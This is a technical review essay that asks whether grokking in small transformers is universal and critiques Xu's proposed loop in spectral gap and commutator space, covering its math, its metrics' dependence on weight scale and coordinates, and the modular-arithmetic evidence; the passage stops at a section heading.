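# Is grokking a universal training phenomenon? Evidence from networks trained on one, two and three modular arithmetic tasks

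## What grokking is and what it would mean for it to be universal

Grokking, or delayed generalisation, is a pattern in the training of some machine-learning models. The model fits its training data early but begins to succeed on held-out data only much later, often after thousands of further steps. More commonly, performance on both improves together. In February 2026, Yongzhong Xu reported in three preprints that small neural networks that grok all trace the same loop in a plot of two properties of their weights, and called the loop universal. Researchers have called grokking, and the networks that grok, universal in several senses, and evidence for one sense often doesn't support another.

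### Addition modulo 97

In addition modulo 97, sums wrap round at 97 as hours do at 12, so 60 + 50 gives 110 − 97 = 13. Each input is a whole number from 0 to 96, so the full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained a network on half of this table and tested it on the other half. The network receives each number as a symbol, with nothing to indicate that 14 comes after 13. Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

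The network had memorised its half of the table by step 500, but its accuracy on the other half, the test half, didn't reach 90% until about step 2,900, averaged over three seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices). The grok step is the step at which test accuracy first reaches 90%. To count as having grokked, a run also had to reach 98% and stay there for three checks in a row. For two of the six operations Xu tried, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, test accuracy never rose above 78%.

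The name and the basic experiment come from *Grokking*, a 2022 OpenAI paper by Power, Burda and colleagues. The word comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. In the paper's best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-back half of the table took close to a million steps to reach that level. The researchers had lengthened the run and switched off weight decay, explained below, to show how late generalisation can begin. The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a harder task, with 25–30% of the table used for training, removing a further 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. On some operations, networks never generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table.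 Many others have since repeated and extended the experiment, but Xu's arithmetic networks still follow the original set-up closely.

### What happens in a training step

A neural network computes its answers using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The addition network has about 290,000 of them. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the answers are. In each training step, the computer takes a batch of examples, here 512 pairs, and calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. At 512 pairs a step, a grok step of 2,900 means the network has processed each training pair more than 300 times.

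AdamW determines these moves, scaling each weight's move by the recent history of its gradients. It also applies weight decay by multiplying each weight at every step by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate (the general size of the moves) and λ is the decay strength. With Xu's usual settings, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay shrinks every weight by a thousandth per step, so a weight with no gradient acting on it would halve in about 700 steps. Weight decay keeps pushing the weights towards zero long after the network has fitted the training data, and it greatly affects the length of the delay.

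Xu's networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer turns each input symbol into a vector, here a list of 128 numbers, and a mechanism called attention moves information from one position in the input to another. The query matrix W_Q turns the vector xᵢ at one position into a "query", and the key matrix W_K turns the vector xⱼ at another into a "key". The match between them,

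(W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ,

determines how strongly position *i* draws on position *j*. (Four "heads" do this side by side, each with its own share of the two matrices.) The addition network has only two positions, one for *a* and one for *b*, and the output layer reads the answer from the first. Attention is therefore the only route by which *b* can affect the answer.

Singular values describe how a matrix stretches space. W_Q maps the set of all vectors of length one to an ellipsoid, and the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on. If σ₁ is far larger than the rest, the matrix stretches vectors mainly along one direction. If σ₁ and σ₂ are nearly equal, no single direction dominates, and a small change in the weights can greatly change the direction of the longest axis.

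### Four claims that "universal" can make

Calling grokking universal could mean that delayed generalisation occurs in many settings, or that the finished networks use the same algorithm for the task. It could also mean that the delay has the same cause everywhere, or, as in Xu's claim about a loop, that the weights follow the same path during training, wherever that path ends.

The claim that grokking occurs in many settings is the best supported. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts from the similarity between examples. Inducing grokking on images, language and molecules shows that it can occur on such data, but not that it usually does. Wide occurrence also isn't evidence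 that the loop, as Xu defines it, is universal, because a linear regression has no query or key matrix and so has no loop to trace.

Liu and colleagues also proposed a cause. They argued that when loss is plotted against the overall size of the weights, the training loss typically looks like an L and the test loss like a U. Large weights can fit the training data, but only weights of intermediate size do well on new data. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly and generalise only once the weights have shrunk. This could be true of every network that groks, even if the weights shrank by a different route in each one.

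### Two results on finished networks

In 2023, two groups of researchers examined the internals of trained networks and showed that the claims about algorithm and path are separate. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) used mathematical groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the set, where the rule meets certain conditions. One example is the numbers 0 to 112 under addition modulo 113. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, which are combined by doing one reordering after another. The result can depend on which reordering comes first.

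They proposed that networks use one method for all such tasks. The network assigns each member *g* a matrix ρ(*g*), so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined member: ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). It then scores each candidate answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the member that undoes *c*. For the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(2πk(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*), where *n* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number called the frequency.

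A group generally has several such systems of matrices, called representations, and the networks differed in which ones they used. Chughtai and colleagues examined seven groups, two architectures and four seeds for each, and found the method in every case. But in 50 runs on S₅ that differed only in seed, the networks ended with different representations and different numbers of them. Even networks with the same representations could acquire them in different orders. They took this as evidence for "weak" universality, in which networks share common principles but the details vary arbitrarily, and against "strong" universality, in which the same components appear in every network. The S₅ runs consistently grokked, so they shared the delay but not the components. The varying order also means that two networks can reach the same kind of solution by different paths. *On the geometry and topology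 of representations* (2025) notes that earlier studies of modular addition all reported disjoint circuits for different frequencies, which fits this picture of separate components.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a deeper difference within a single task, addition modulo 59. Both of the algorithms in their title begin by placing the numbers around a circle, so that *a* sits at the angle w*a*, with w = 2πk/59. The clock algorithm adds the two angles, as one does in working out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. That requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and attention can supply it. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle, and finds which "slice" it falls in. For this, absolute values are enough, and ordinary network layers produce those easily. The resulting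 scores for a candidate *c* are

- clock: cos(w(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(w(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(w(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor makes the pizza unreliable when *a* and *b* lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. It can also be used to test whether a network uses the pizza or the clock. In a network whose attention the researchers had fixed at a constant value, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores from any one of its main circles, and the clock formula for about 75%. Using several circles at once compensated for the pizza's weakness. The same network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

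Zhong and colleagues moved networks from one algorithm to the other by varying the mix of ordinary and constant attention. Clocks dominated when the share of ordinary attention was high and pizzas when it was low, and wider networks needed a larger share for clocks to dominate. Many networks were neither clocks nor pizzas. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and about 10% of the two-layer ones passed the paper's strict test for circular embeddings. Xu's arithmetic networks have two layers, so they may not all finish as clocks.

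The network with constant attention adds correctly even though its query and key matrices have no influence on its output. Learning modular addition therefore does not require the loop, though the loop may still contribute something in networks that use those matrices.

It is debatable how different the two algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined one of the pizza networks from the 2023 study alongside a clock network, and concluded that both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders under several divisors. Neurons that share a frequency favour a set of roughly evenly spaced answers (about four apart, for one frequency in the pizza network), and adding up the sets for several frequencies identifies the correct answer. On this account,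 the clock and the pizza use the same abstract algorithm but implement it differently. A claim that networks share an algorithm must therefore specify the level of description, as must a claim that they share a path. For example, "every run traces a loop" may be true if any curve of roughly the right shape counts, but false if the events along it must occur in a set order.

### Xu's claim and the evidence it needs

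Xu (2026) makes the claim of universality in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, which covers networks that learn two or three arithmetic tasks at once and draws on earlier results for one. Xu plots each training run on a plane, with the spectral gap σ₁ − σ₂ of W_Q on one axis and the matrix commutator, which measures how much the order of multiplying W_Q and W_K matters, on the other. According to Xu, every grokking run traces a loop through competition (a small gap and a rising commutator), instability (the gap opens and the commutator peaks) and alignment of the two matrices (a large gap and a collapsing commutator, at which point generalisation appears). Runs that only memorise their training data wander without forming a loop. Xu infers that grokking reflects "a generic geometric transition in the attention operator" and is not specific to a task. A companion preprint, *Early-Warning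 Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), extends the analysis to bracket sequences and command translation, where the gap opens after the grok step. For arithmetic, however, Xu makes a causal claim by calling the opening of the gap a necessary precursor to generalisation.

Accuracy curves are enough to show how generally grokking occurs, provided they come from many kinds of model and data and the researchers report how special the training conditions had to be. To show that networks learn the same algorithm, researchers have to examine the trained networks and check that the proposed computation produces their outputs. Chughtai and colleagues did this for one S₅ network by keeping only the two components of its output that their theory predicted. The test loss fell by 70%, which suggests that the discarded parts were mostly noise.

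Showing that runs share a path requires weights saved throughout training, over many runs and seeds, and a definition of "the same loop" settled before anyone looks at the plots. It also requires well-chosen control runs that change only one factor. Without them, a path peculiar to grokking looks just like one that any network would follow under the same weight decay. Showing that the loop causes generalisation is harder still. Even if the loop appeared in every grokking run and in no other, generalisation might produce the loop, or weight decay might drive both. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to intervene in training, for instance by keeping the gap closed while leaving weight decay on, and see whether the network still generalises.

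## How the loop is computed from the attention weights

The spectral gap and the matrix commutator depend only on the weights, so anyone with saved copies of the weights can plot the path without knowing whether the network generalised.

### From saved weights to a path

The training program saves copies of the weights (checkpoints) at regular intervals. For one layer of the network, Xu takes W_Q and W_K from each checkpoint and computes

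- the spectral gap of W_Q, g = σ₁ − σ₂
- the matrix commutator, C = ‖W_Q W_K − W_K W_Q‖.

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. Each checkpoint gives one point (g, C), and joining the points in order gives the path.

C is zero when the order of multiplication makes no difference. Suppose that W_Q doubles the width of a square picture and W_K turns the picture through 90 degrees. The picture ends up tall if it is widened first and wide if it is turned first. Here, C is √2, or about 1.41. Xu interprets C as how far the two matrices are from being simultaneously diagonalisable, which roughly means sharing a set of directions that each matrix stretches without turning.

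In terms of g and C, the three stages of the path are:

| Stage | Spectral gap g | Matrix commutator C | Xu's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | small | rising | two directions of nearly equal strength compete |
| Instability | opening | at its peak | one direction begins to dominate |
| Alignment | large | falling | W_Q and W_K settle into shared directions, and the network generalises |

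With g on the horizontal axis, the path climbs near the left edge, turns right at the top and comes down on the right. The definition does not require the path to return to its starting point. The stages depend on which way g and C are moving, and Xu sets no numerical threshold for a "small" or "large" gap.

The plots also have limited time resolution. In the experiments on bracket sequences and command translation, Xu saved the weights every 200 to 500 steps and smoothed the path by averaging three neighbouring checkpoints, which span at least 400 steps.

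Xu also uses "spectral gap" for other quantities. In the later paper *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), it means σ₂² − σ₃², computed from a matrix whose rows are five consecutive changes to the attention weights. That gap describes how the weights recently changed, whereas g describes the query matrix itself, and the two can behave differently in the same run.

### Why near-equal singular values might cause instability

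In Xu's explanation of the loop, a matrix's leading direction is unstable when σ₁ ≈ σ₂. Different batches of training examples can turn that direction different ways, so W_Q and W_K do not settle into a common set of directions. Once one direction becomes dominant, it is harder to turn, and the two matrices can align.

The leading direction of W_Q, the one it stretches most, can be sensitive to small changes in the weights. If W_Q is diag(2, 1), the two-by-two matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries turns this direction by about 0.6 degrees. The same addition to diag(1.01, 1) turns it by about 32 degrees.

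The Davis–Kahan theorem, to which Xu appeals, makes this precise. Suppose that a symmetric matrix changes by an amount E, and that a distance δ separates the eigenvalue of its leading direction from the other eigenvalues. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it doesn't turn.) The angle θ through which the leading direction moves then satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/δ.

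W_Q is not generally symmetric, but W_QᵀW_Q is, and its leading direction is the one that W_Q stretches most. Its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values, so

δ = σ₁² − σ₂² = (σ₁ − σ₂)(σ₁ + σ₂).

As g shrinks, so does δ, and the theorem allows a larger rotation. (Strictly, δ compares eigenvalues from before the change with eigenvalues from after it, which matters little when E is small.)

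The theorem sets an upper limit on the rotation, so a small gap allows instability but doesn't cause it. Training also begins with a small gap. In the bracket-sequence networks, Xu found that the three largest singular values of W_Q started at about 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. Large random matrices generally have closely spaced leading singular values, so a network can begin with σ₁ ≈ σ₂ whether or not it will later grok.

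A further difficulty is that unstable directions need not produce a high C. In the example above, let W_K = diag(1, 2). C is zero before the off-diagonal entries are added to diag(1.01, 1). Adding them rotates the leading direction by 32 degrees but raises C to only 0.014. In general, a change E in W_Q can alter C by at most √2‖E‖‖W_K‖, and this bound does not depend on the gap between σ₁ and σ₂. When σ₁ and σ₂ are nearly equal, the matrix stretches every direction in their plane by about the same amount, so it hardly matters which one counts as the leading direction. The Davis–Kahan theorem therefore explains why the leading directions might be unstable during competition, but not why C should rise.

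### The commutator defect

Xu also tracks a quantity with a confusingly similar name. The commutator defect, D, measures whether the order of two training steps matters. Let θ₀ be the complete list of the network's weights, and let A and B be two batches of training examples with gradients g_A and g_B. Taking a step on A and then a step on B leads to

θ_AB = θ₀ − ηg_A(θ₀) − ηg_B(θ₀ − ηg_A(θ₀)),

where η is the step size. Reversing the order gives θ_BA. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the lengths of the two steps:

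D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖).

For example, take a model with two weights, x = 1 and y = 1, whose loss is x²/2 on batch A and (x + y)²/2 on batch B, and set η to 0.1. A step on A followed by a step on B ends at (0.71, 0.81), and the opposite order ends at (0.72, 0.80). The end points are about 0.014 apart, the steps on A and B from (1, 1) have lengths 0.1 and 0.28, and D is 0.5. This model has no query or key matrix, so it has no C.

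For small steps, the distance between the end points is approximately η²‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖, where H_A and H_B are the Hessians, matrices that describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. D therefore measures curvature. If the gradient on each batch were the same everywhere, the order of the steps would make no difference and D would be zero.

Xu measures D every 100 to 500 steps, taking the median over five fresh pairs of batches. The trial steps are plain gradient steps of size 0.001, without the adjustments that AdamW makes in the real training. Xu dates the onset of the defect to the first measurement that exceeds both 20 and ten times the baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements.

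Xu calls D "scale-normalized". Dividing by the two step lengths removes η, but D still depends on the size of the gradients. If both gradients halve while the Hessians stay the same, the numerator halves, the denominator falls to a quarter and D doubles. Gradients usually shrink as a network fits its training data, so part of a rise in D could come from smaller gradients. The Hessians usually change too, so the size of this effect is hard to predict without measuring both.

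D and C can change independently because D depends on every weight, the loss and the training data, while C depends only on the weight matrices W_Q and W_K. In Xu's account, D rises first, as the curvature of the loss changes, and W_Q and W_K rearrange later.

### What C measures: the size of the weights

The calculations from here on follow from the definitions of g and C and are not Xu's. They show to what extent a change in C is evidence that W_Q and W_K have aligned.

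Halving both matrices halves g and reduces C to a quarter, because every term in C is a product of one entry from each matrix. C will therefore rise and fall as the weights grow and then shrink, even if every direction stays the same. Growing both matrices by only 41% doubles C. With Xu's usual settings, about 700 steps of weight decay with no gradient would cut C to a quarter.

However, uniform shrinkage cannot produce the whole loop. It moves a run towards the origin along the curve C = C₀(g/g₀)², where g₀ and C₀ are the starting values, so g and C fall together. In the alignment stage, C falls while g is large or still growing, which requires some directions to shrink more than others.

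Weight decay can widen the gap between singular values when the gradient offsets the decay in one direction but not in the others. Suppose W_Q has singular values 2 and 1.9, and the gradient holds the larger one steady while weight decay halves the smaller one. The gap grows from 0.1 to 1.05, even though the matrix as a whole shrinks. Experiments that vary weight decay could test whether Xu's loops arise this way.

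The Böttcher–Wenzel inequality offers a way to correct for size. It states that

C ≤ √2‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖.

Dividing C by this limit gives a normalised commutator, Ĉ, which lies between 0 and 1 and does not change when either matrix is multiplied by a constant. In the example of the two singular values, if W_K has the same norm as W_Q throughout, the limit on C falls from about 10.8 to 6.9 as the gap opens.

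All three of Xu's February papers plot C without this correction. One figure rescales the curves to run from 0 to 1 so that readers can compare their timing, but this doesn't remove any rise or fall that comes from the size of the weights. Recomputing the loop with Ĉ would not take long, since Xu has published the code for the single-task experiments and says they take about nine hours to reproduce on one Apple computer.

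The starting values of C show how much depends on size. Xu reports about 8 for the bracket-sequence network, whose matrices are 128 × 128, and about 11 for the command-translation network, whose matrices are 256 × 256. For two random d × d matrices with independent entries, C is typically about

√(2/d) · ‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖.

A random 128 × 128 matrix whose largest singular value is 1.39 has a norm of about 7.9, which gives C ≈ 7.7. Doubling the width while keeping the same largest singular value multiplies C by √2, from 8 to about 11. The initial difference in C between the two networks is therefore what their widths alone would produce. Their normalised commutators would be only about 0.09 and 0.06, because the commutators of large random matrices are far below the limit.

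Other work on attention often uses similar normalisation. Composition scores, which estimate how strongly one attention head feeds into another, divide the size of a matrix product by the sizes of its factors. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) examined these denominators for 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. The norm of the query–key product was large in the first layer and decreased with depth, while the norm of the value–output product gradually increased. The paper conjectures that these large changes are one reason the scores can be hard to use for comparing heads. Reporting the two norms alongside Ĉ would keep such changes visible.

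### What C measures: the choice of coordinates

C also has a more basic problem, which normalising it does not fix. Attention scores depend on W_QᵀW_K, but C contains W_Q W_K, which would mean applying the query matrix to a vector that has already become a key. No transformer does this when it computes attention. The product W_Q W_K pairs each coordinate of a key with the same-numbered coordinate of an input vector, although the two sets of coordinates are separate and merely have the same size.

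If the lists differ in length, C does not exist. In grouped-query attention, which many language models use, several query heads share one key matrix, so W_K has fewer rows than W_Q and the two cannot be multiplied in both orders. The same difficulty arises when Xu looks at heads separately. Each head in the bracket-sequence network has a 32 × 128 share of W_Q and of W_K, so Xu takes a 32 × 32 block from each, which leaves out three-quarters of the head's query and key weights.

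The commutator C can be zero even when W_Q and W_K stretch most along different directions. For example, if W_Q = diag(2, 1) and W_K = diag(1, 2), then C = 0 because diagonal matrices commute, but W_Q stretches most along the first axis and W_K along the second. The attention scores depend on W_QᵀW_K, which here equals 2I, where I is the identity matrix.

Now multiply both matrices on the left by a 90-degree rotation, R. Writing each matrix row by row, with a semicolon between rows,

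- R = (0, −1; 1, 0)
- RW_Q = (0, −1; 2, 0)
- RW_K = (0, −2; 1, 0).

The rotation turns every query and key through the same angle, so their dot products stay the same: (RW_Q)ᵀ(RW_K) = W_QᵀRᵀRW_K = W_QᵀW_K = 2I. The singular values are still 2 and 1, so g is also unchanged. But the two products that make up C are now diag(−1, −4) and diag(−4, −1), which differ by diag(3, −3), so C rises from 0 to 3√2, or about 4.24, and Ĉ from 0 to 0.6. The original and rotated weights produce identical attention, yet as measured by C the original pair is perfectly aligned and the rotated pair is far from aligned.

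A network can also move horizontally in Xu's plane without changing its output. For example, doubling W_Q and halving W_K doubles g but leaves C and every attention score unchanged.

### Published work on the symmetry

Both changes are cases of a known symmetry of attention. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_Q by AW_Q and W_K by A⁻ᵀW_K, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A, leaves the scores unchanged because Aᵀ and A⁻ᵀ cancel in the product W_QᵀW_K. For a rotation, A⁻ᵀ equals A. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) states the symmetry in this form, and *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) gives a short proof with the matrices multiplied on the right instead of the left.

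In a layer with several heads, each head has its own A (*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, 2025). Xu's arithmetic networks have four heads with 32 coordinates each, so the four 32 × 32 matrices have 4,096 free numbers per layer. The layer has 32,768 query and key weights, so one in eight of the independent ways of changing those weights has no effect on attention.

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves a converse for grouped-query attention. If the matrices have full rank and the heads are distinct, then invertible matrices of this kind account for all sets of weights that compute the same function. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) credits Wang and Wang with a complete description of the symmetry for standard transformers, including those with rotary position embedding, which encodes a symbol's position by rotating its query and key. With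 this embedding, many of the rotations that would otherwise leave the scores unchanged alter them. Rescaling still leaves the scores unchanged, according to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026).

Some researchers avoid the problem by using only quantities that the symmetry doesn't change. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) represents each head by its query–key product and its value–output product, which together determine what the head does. A version of the loop could use the singular values of each head's W_QᵀW_K instead of those of W_Q. In the rotation example, both singular values of W_QᵀW_K are 2 before and after the transformation.

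### Does AdamW make the coordinates meaningful?

In Xu's defence, C describes weights trained with AdamW, which scales each weight's update separately and so does not treat all coordinates as interchangeable. Rotating the queries and keys by 45 degrees would mix the gradients of different weights, and AdamW would then follow a different path. Rescaling also affects training. *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that it makes the query gradients larger and the key gradients smaller, or the reverse. Training might therefore give some coordinates a special role that C picks up.

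This defence does not cover the 90-degree rotation, which exchanges two coordinates and reverses the sign of one. AdamW applies the same rule to every weight, and reversing the sign of a weight's gradients only reverses its updates. So if two runs train on the same batches, and the second starts with a rotated copy of the first run's query and key matrices, the second will remain a rotated copy throughout. It will have the same accuracy, the same grok step and the same g at every checkpoint, but it can have a different C. If the program draws the starting weights independently, with positive and negative values equally likely, the two starts are equally probable.

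The coordinates of the vectors that pass between layers are just as interchangeable, provided that nothing in the architecture singles out particular ones, as a fixed table of position codes would. Averaging C² over all such renumberings and sign changes gives

(2/d)(‖W_Q‖²‖W_K‖² − T²),

where T is the sum of the products of matching entries in W_Q and W_K. In the two-by-two example, half the arrangements give C = 0 and half give C = 3√2, so the average of C² is 9. The formula gives 25 − 16 = 9 as well.

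Averaged over many seeds, C² depends only on the sizes of the two matrices and on their overlap, T. If C² collapses during training, the weights have shrunk or W_Q and W_K have become more nearly proportional. Shared eigenvectors have no separate effect on the average. Calculating both terms from Xu's checkpoints would show which is responsible.

D passes the test that C fails, because plain gradient steps rotate with the weights, so rotating the queries and keys leaves the distances in D unchanged. Another option is to change the optimiser. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) develops ways of adjusting gradients that respect a network's symmetries, including rotations within each attention head. If networks trained this way still grokked but followed different paths in Xu's plane, the shape of the loop would depend partly on AdamW.

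## The loop in networks trained on one task

For single tasks, Xu trained a two-layer transformer with about 290,000 weights on six operations modulo 97, using half of each table for training. Each operation had three seeds and two settings of weight decay, λ = 1 and λ = 0, which makes 36 conditions. With λ = 1, the networks grokked on four operations and never on the other two:

| Operation | Mean grok step |
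|---|---|
| a² + b² | about 1,900 |
| a × b | about 2,600 |
| a + b | about 2,900 |
| a − b | about 3,400 |
| a² + ab + b² | never |
| a³ + ab | never |

### How different are the tasks?

The four successful operations are closely related. The network receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, so renaming the symbols hardly changes the task. Subtraction is addition with each *b* renamed −*b*, and a² + b² is addition with each number replaced by its square. Multiplication can also be rewritten as addition, as Power and colleagues pointed out. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, and multiplying two powers of 5 means adding their exponents modulo 96.

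An experiment on transfer supports this view. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) froze parts of a network that had grokked one operation and trained a new network around them. When training data was scarce, frozen transformer layers from addition helped the new network learn multiplication faster, and layers from multiplication did the same for addition. Frozen embeddings, the vectors that represent the symbols, hindered learning in both directions. This is roughly what we would expect if the two tasks differ mainly in how the symbols are labelled. Between addition and subtraction, the embeddings transferred well but the layers did not.

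The query and key matrices belong to the layers, so finding the same loop in addition and multiplication is only weak evidence that it appears across tasks. Subtraction is a somewhat better test.

The two operations that fail combine a sum with a product. One is a³ + ab = a(a² + b), and the other, modulo 97, equals (a − 35b)(a − 61b). *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports a similar divide in networks without attention, also trained on half of the table. They generalised on operations of the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)), where h, g₁ and g₂ each take a single number, but failed to after small additions to the formula. Test accuracy was 100% for (4a + b²)³ and 2.27% for (4a + b²)³ + ab. In transformers, Furuta and colleagues found no clear internal pattern for the harder kind of polynomial.

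The two failing operations might grok with more data, since Power and colleagues found that more complicated operations need a larger share of the table. A network that grokked a² + ab + b² at λ = 1 would allow a more demanding test of the loop, because that task is not simply addition with the numbers relabelled.

### One run, step by step

Xu gives a dated sequence for one addition run, with seed 42:

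| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 1,700 | σ₁ and σ₂ of W_Q are nearly equal |
| 2,000 | the commutator defect D starts to rise sharply |
| 2,700 | the matrix commutator C peaks |
| 2,800 | one singular direction dominates |
| 3,100 | test accuracy reaches 90% |

The network had fitted its training data long before the first of these events. In the plane of spectral gap and matrix commutator, test accuracy stays at chance during competition and instability, and rises as the path enters the alignment region. In the other three successful operations, the order is the same. The gap reaches its minimum, then the defect rises, then C peaks, and then accuracy rises.

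The order of events fits Xu's three stages, but the timing fits Xu's explanation less well. If nearly equal singular values make the attention matrices unstable, the instability should be greatest around step 1,700. C peaks 1,000 steps later, when the gap between the singular values is already widening. The delay is less puzzling if, as the definitions imply, a small gap allows the leading direction to turn but does not force C to rise.

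Xu saved the weights every 100 steps, and only one checkpoint separates the peak of C from when one direction becomes dominant. It is therefore hard to tell from the data which came first.

Weight decay could account for much of the fall in C. Over the 400 steps between the peak and the grok step, weight decay alone would shrink every weight to 67% of its size and C to 45% of its peak, without changing the directions of the two matrices. The fall would be evidence of alignment only if it were larger than this, or if the normalised commutator fell too.

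Training stops once test accuracy has exceeded 98% at three checks in a row, so the path of a successful run ends soon after the network generalises. The plot therefore cannot show whether the gap would stay open and C would stay low if training continued.

### From four plotted paths to twelve runs

Xu describes the sequence as holding for all 12 grokking runs, which cover four operations with three seeds each. With two layers per run, there would be 24 paths. The published phase portraits show four of them, one for each operation, all from the first layer with seed 42.

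The four runs share a seed, so their paths are less independent than paths from four separate experiments. A seed normally fixes the starting weights. If it did here, all four runs began with the same W_Q and W_K, which could explain part of the resemblance between their paths. Plotting the other eight runs would show whether the shape also appears with different starting weights.

Xu's main statistic across all 12 runs concerns a different gap, the one between the second and third singular values. That gap shrank in every run, by a factor of 40 on average, about 1,000 steps before grokking. The evidence is more mixed for the gap on the loop's horizontal axis, between the first and second values. By a weighted measure Xu used to compare the gaps, this one stood out most at the end of training in nine of the 12 runs. The other three grokked without ending in the state that the alignment stage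 describes, at least by this measure.

The phase portraits compare the grokking runs with runs on the same operations at λ = 0, so the two groups differ in weight decay as well as outcome. The portraits omit the runs on a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab at λ = 1, which have the same weight decay as the grokking runs and differ from them only in task and outcome.

### The commutator defect before grokking

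The evidence on the commutator defect is broader, because Xu measured it in every run. Each measurement is the median of nine trials. The onset of the defect came before the grok step in all 12 runs that grokked, by 600 to 1,600 steps (1,117 on average). The longest lead was in a subtraction run, where onset came at step 2,000 and grokking at step 3,600.

Xu tests this ordering with a sign test. If both orders were equally likely, the chance of seeing this one in all 12 runs would be 1 in 4,096. But the test is easy to pass, because anything that reliably happens early in training would also precede grokking in all 12 runs. Fitting the training data, for example, does so by definition.

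The size of the rise is more informative. In the runs that grokked, D rose to between 513 and about 2,000 times its early level, compared with about 30 to 47 times for the two operations that failed to grok. All these runs had the same weight decay, so decay alone can't explain the difference. But harder tasks might produce a smaller rise for some other reason, such as larger gradients late in training, since D increases when gradients shrink.

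This difference is visible only afterwards because, as Xu acknowledges, the two groups' curves overlap early in training. A 30-fold rise is also well above the tenfold rise that forms part of the onset rule, so someone watching D during training would see a warning in runs that never generalise. Xu also found comparable growth in runs on the four easier operations that had no weight decay and did not generalise. Xu therefore calls the onset necessary for grokking but not sufficient.

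### Changing the learning rate

To test whether the lead depends on the learning rate, Xu repeated the experiment on all six operations at six rates from 0.00003 to 0.01, with three seeds each, for 108 runs in total. The same four operations grokked at every rate, and the other two never did. Power and colleagues found a much narrower range for a task on permutations, where the learning rate had to lie within a single order of magnitude.

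Slower training gave a longer lead:

| Learning rate η | Lead as a share of the grok step |
|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 95% |
| 0.0001 | 92% |
| 0.0003 | 88% |
| 0.001 | 43% |
| 0.003 | 24% |

Xu summarises the relation as a power law in which the lead grows in proportion to t^α, where t is the grok step and α = 1.27 ± 0.03. Doubling the time to grokking would multiply the lead by about 2.4. An exponent above 1 cannot hold indefinitely, because the lead would eventually exceed the grok step. The shares in the table show that the exponent already falls as training slows, from about 1.5 between η = 0.001 and η = 0.003 to about 1.02 between the two slowest rates. Because 1.27 is an average over this changing exponent, it is a poor basis for predicting the lead in slower training.

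A 95% lead is also of limited use. At the slowest rate, the networks took about 136,000 steps to grok, and the onset came in the first few thousand. A signal this early gives long notice but is little help in predicting whether or when the networks will generalise.

The sweep is a problem for the claim that onset is necessary for grokking. It covers four operations, six learning rates and three seeds, or 72 runs, but the fit uses only the 43 grokking runs in which Xu could detect an onset. If all 72 grokked, 29 did so without a detectable onset beforehand. This is probably because the networks at the highest learning rate grokked in about 200 steps and D peaked at only 20 to 60, close to the threshold of 20. Finer measurements might reveal a rise in those runs, but under Xu's stated rule, onset isn't a precondition for grokking at every learning rate.

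Xu also tried a much slower set-up, with three layers, η = 0.00005 and λ = 0.1. Two addition runs grokked after about 570,000 steps on average, and the defect rose before grokking in both. The size of the lead is unclear because Xu's summary gives it both as about 558,000 steps, which would be 98% of the grok step, and as 55% of the grok step. In the run that Xu plots, the defect starts to rise at about step 185,000 and the network groks at about step 585,000, so the lead is 68% of the grok step.

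### Weight decay as a clock

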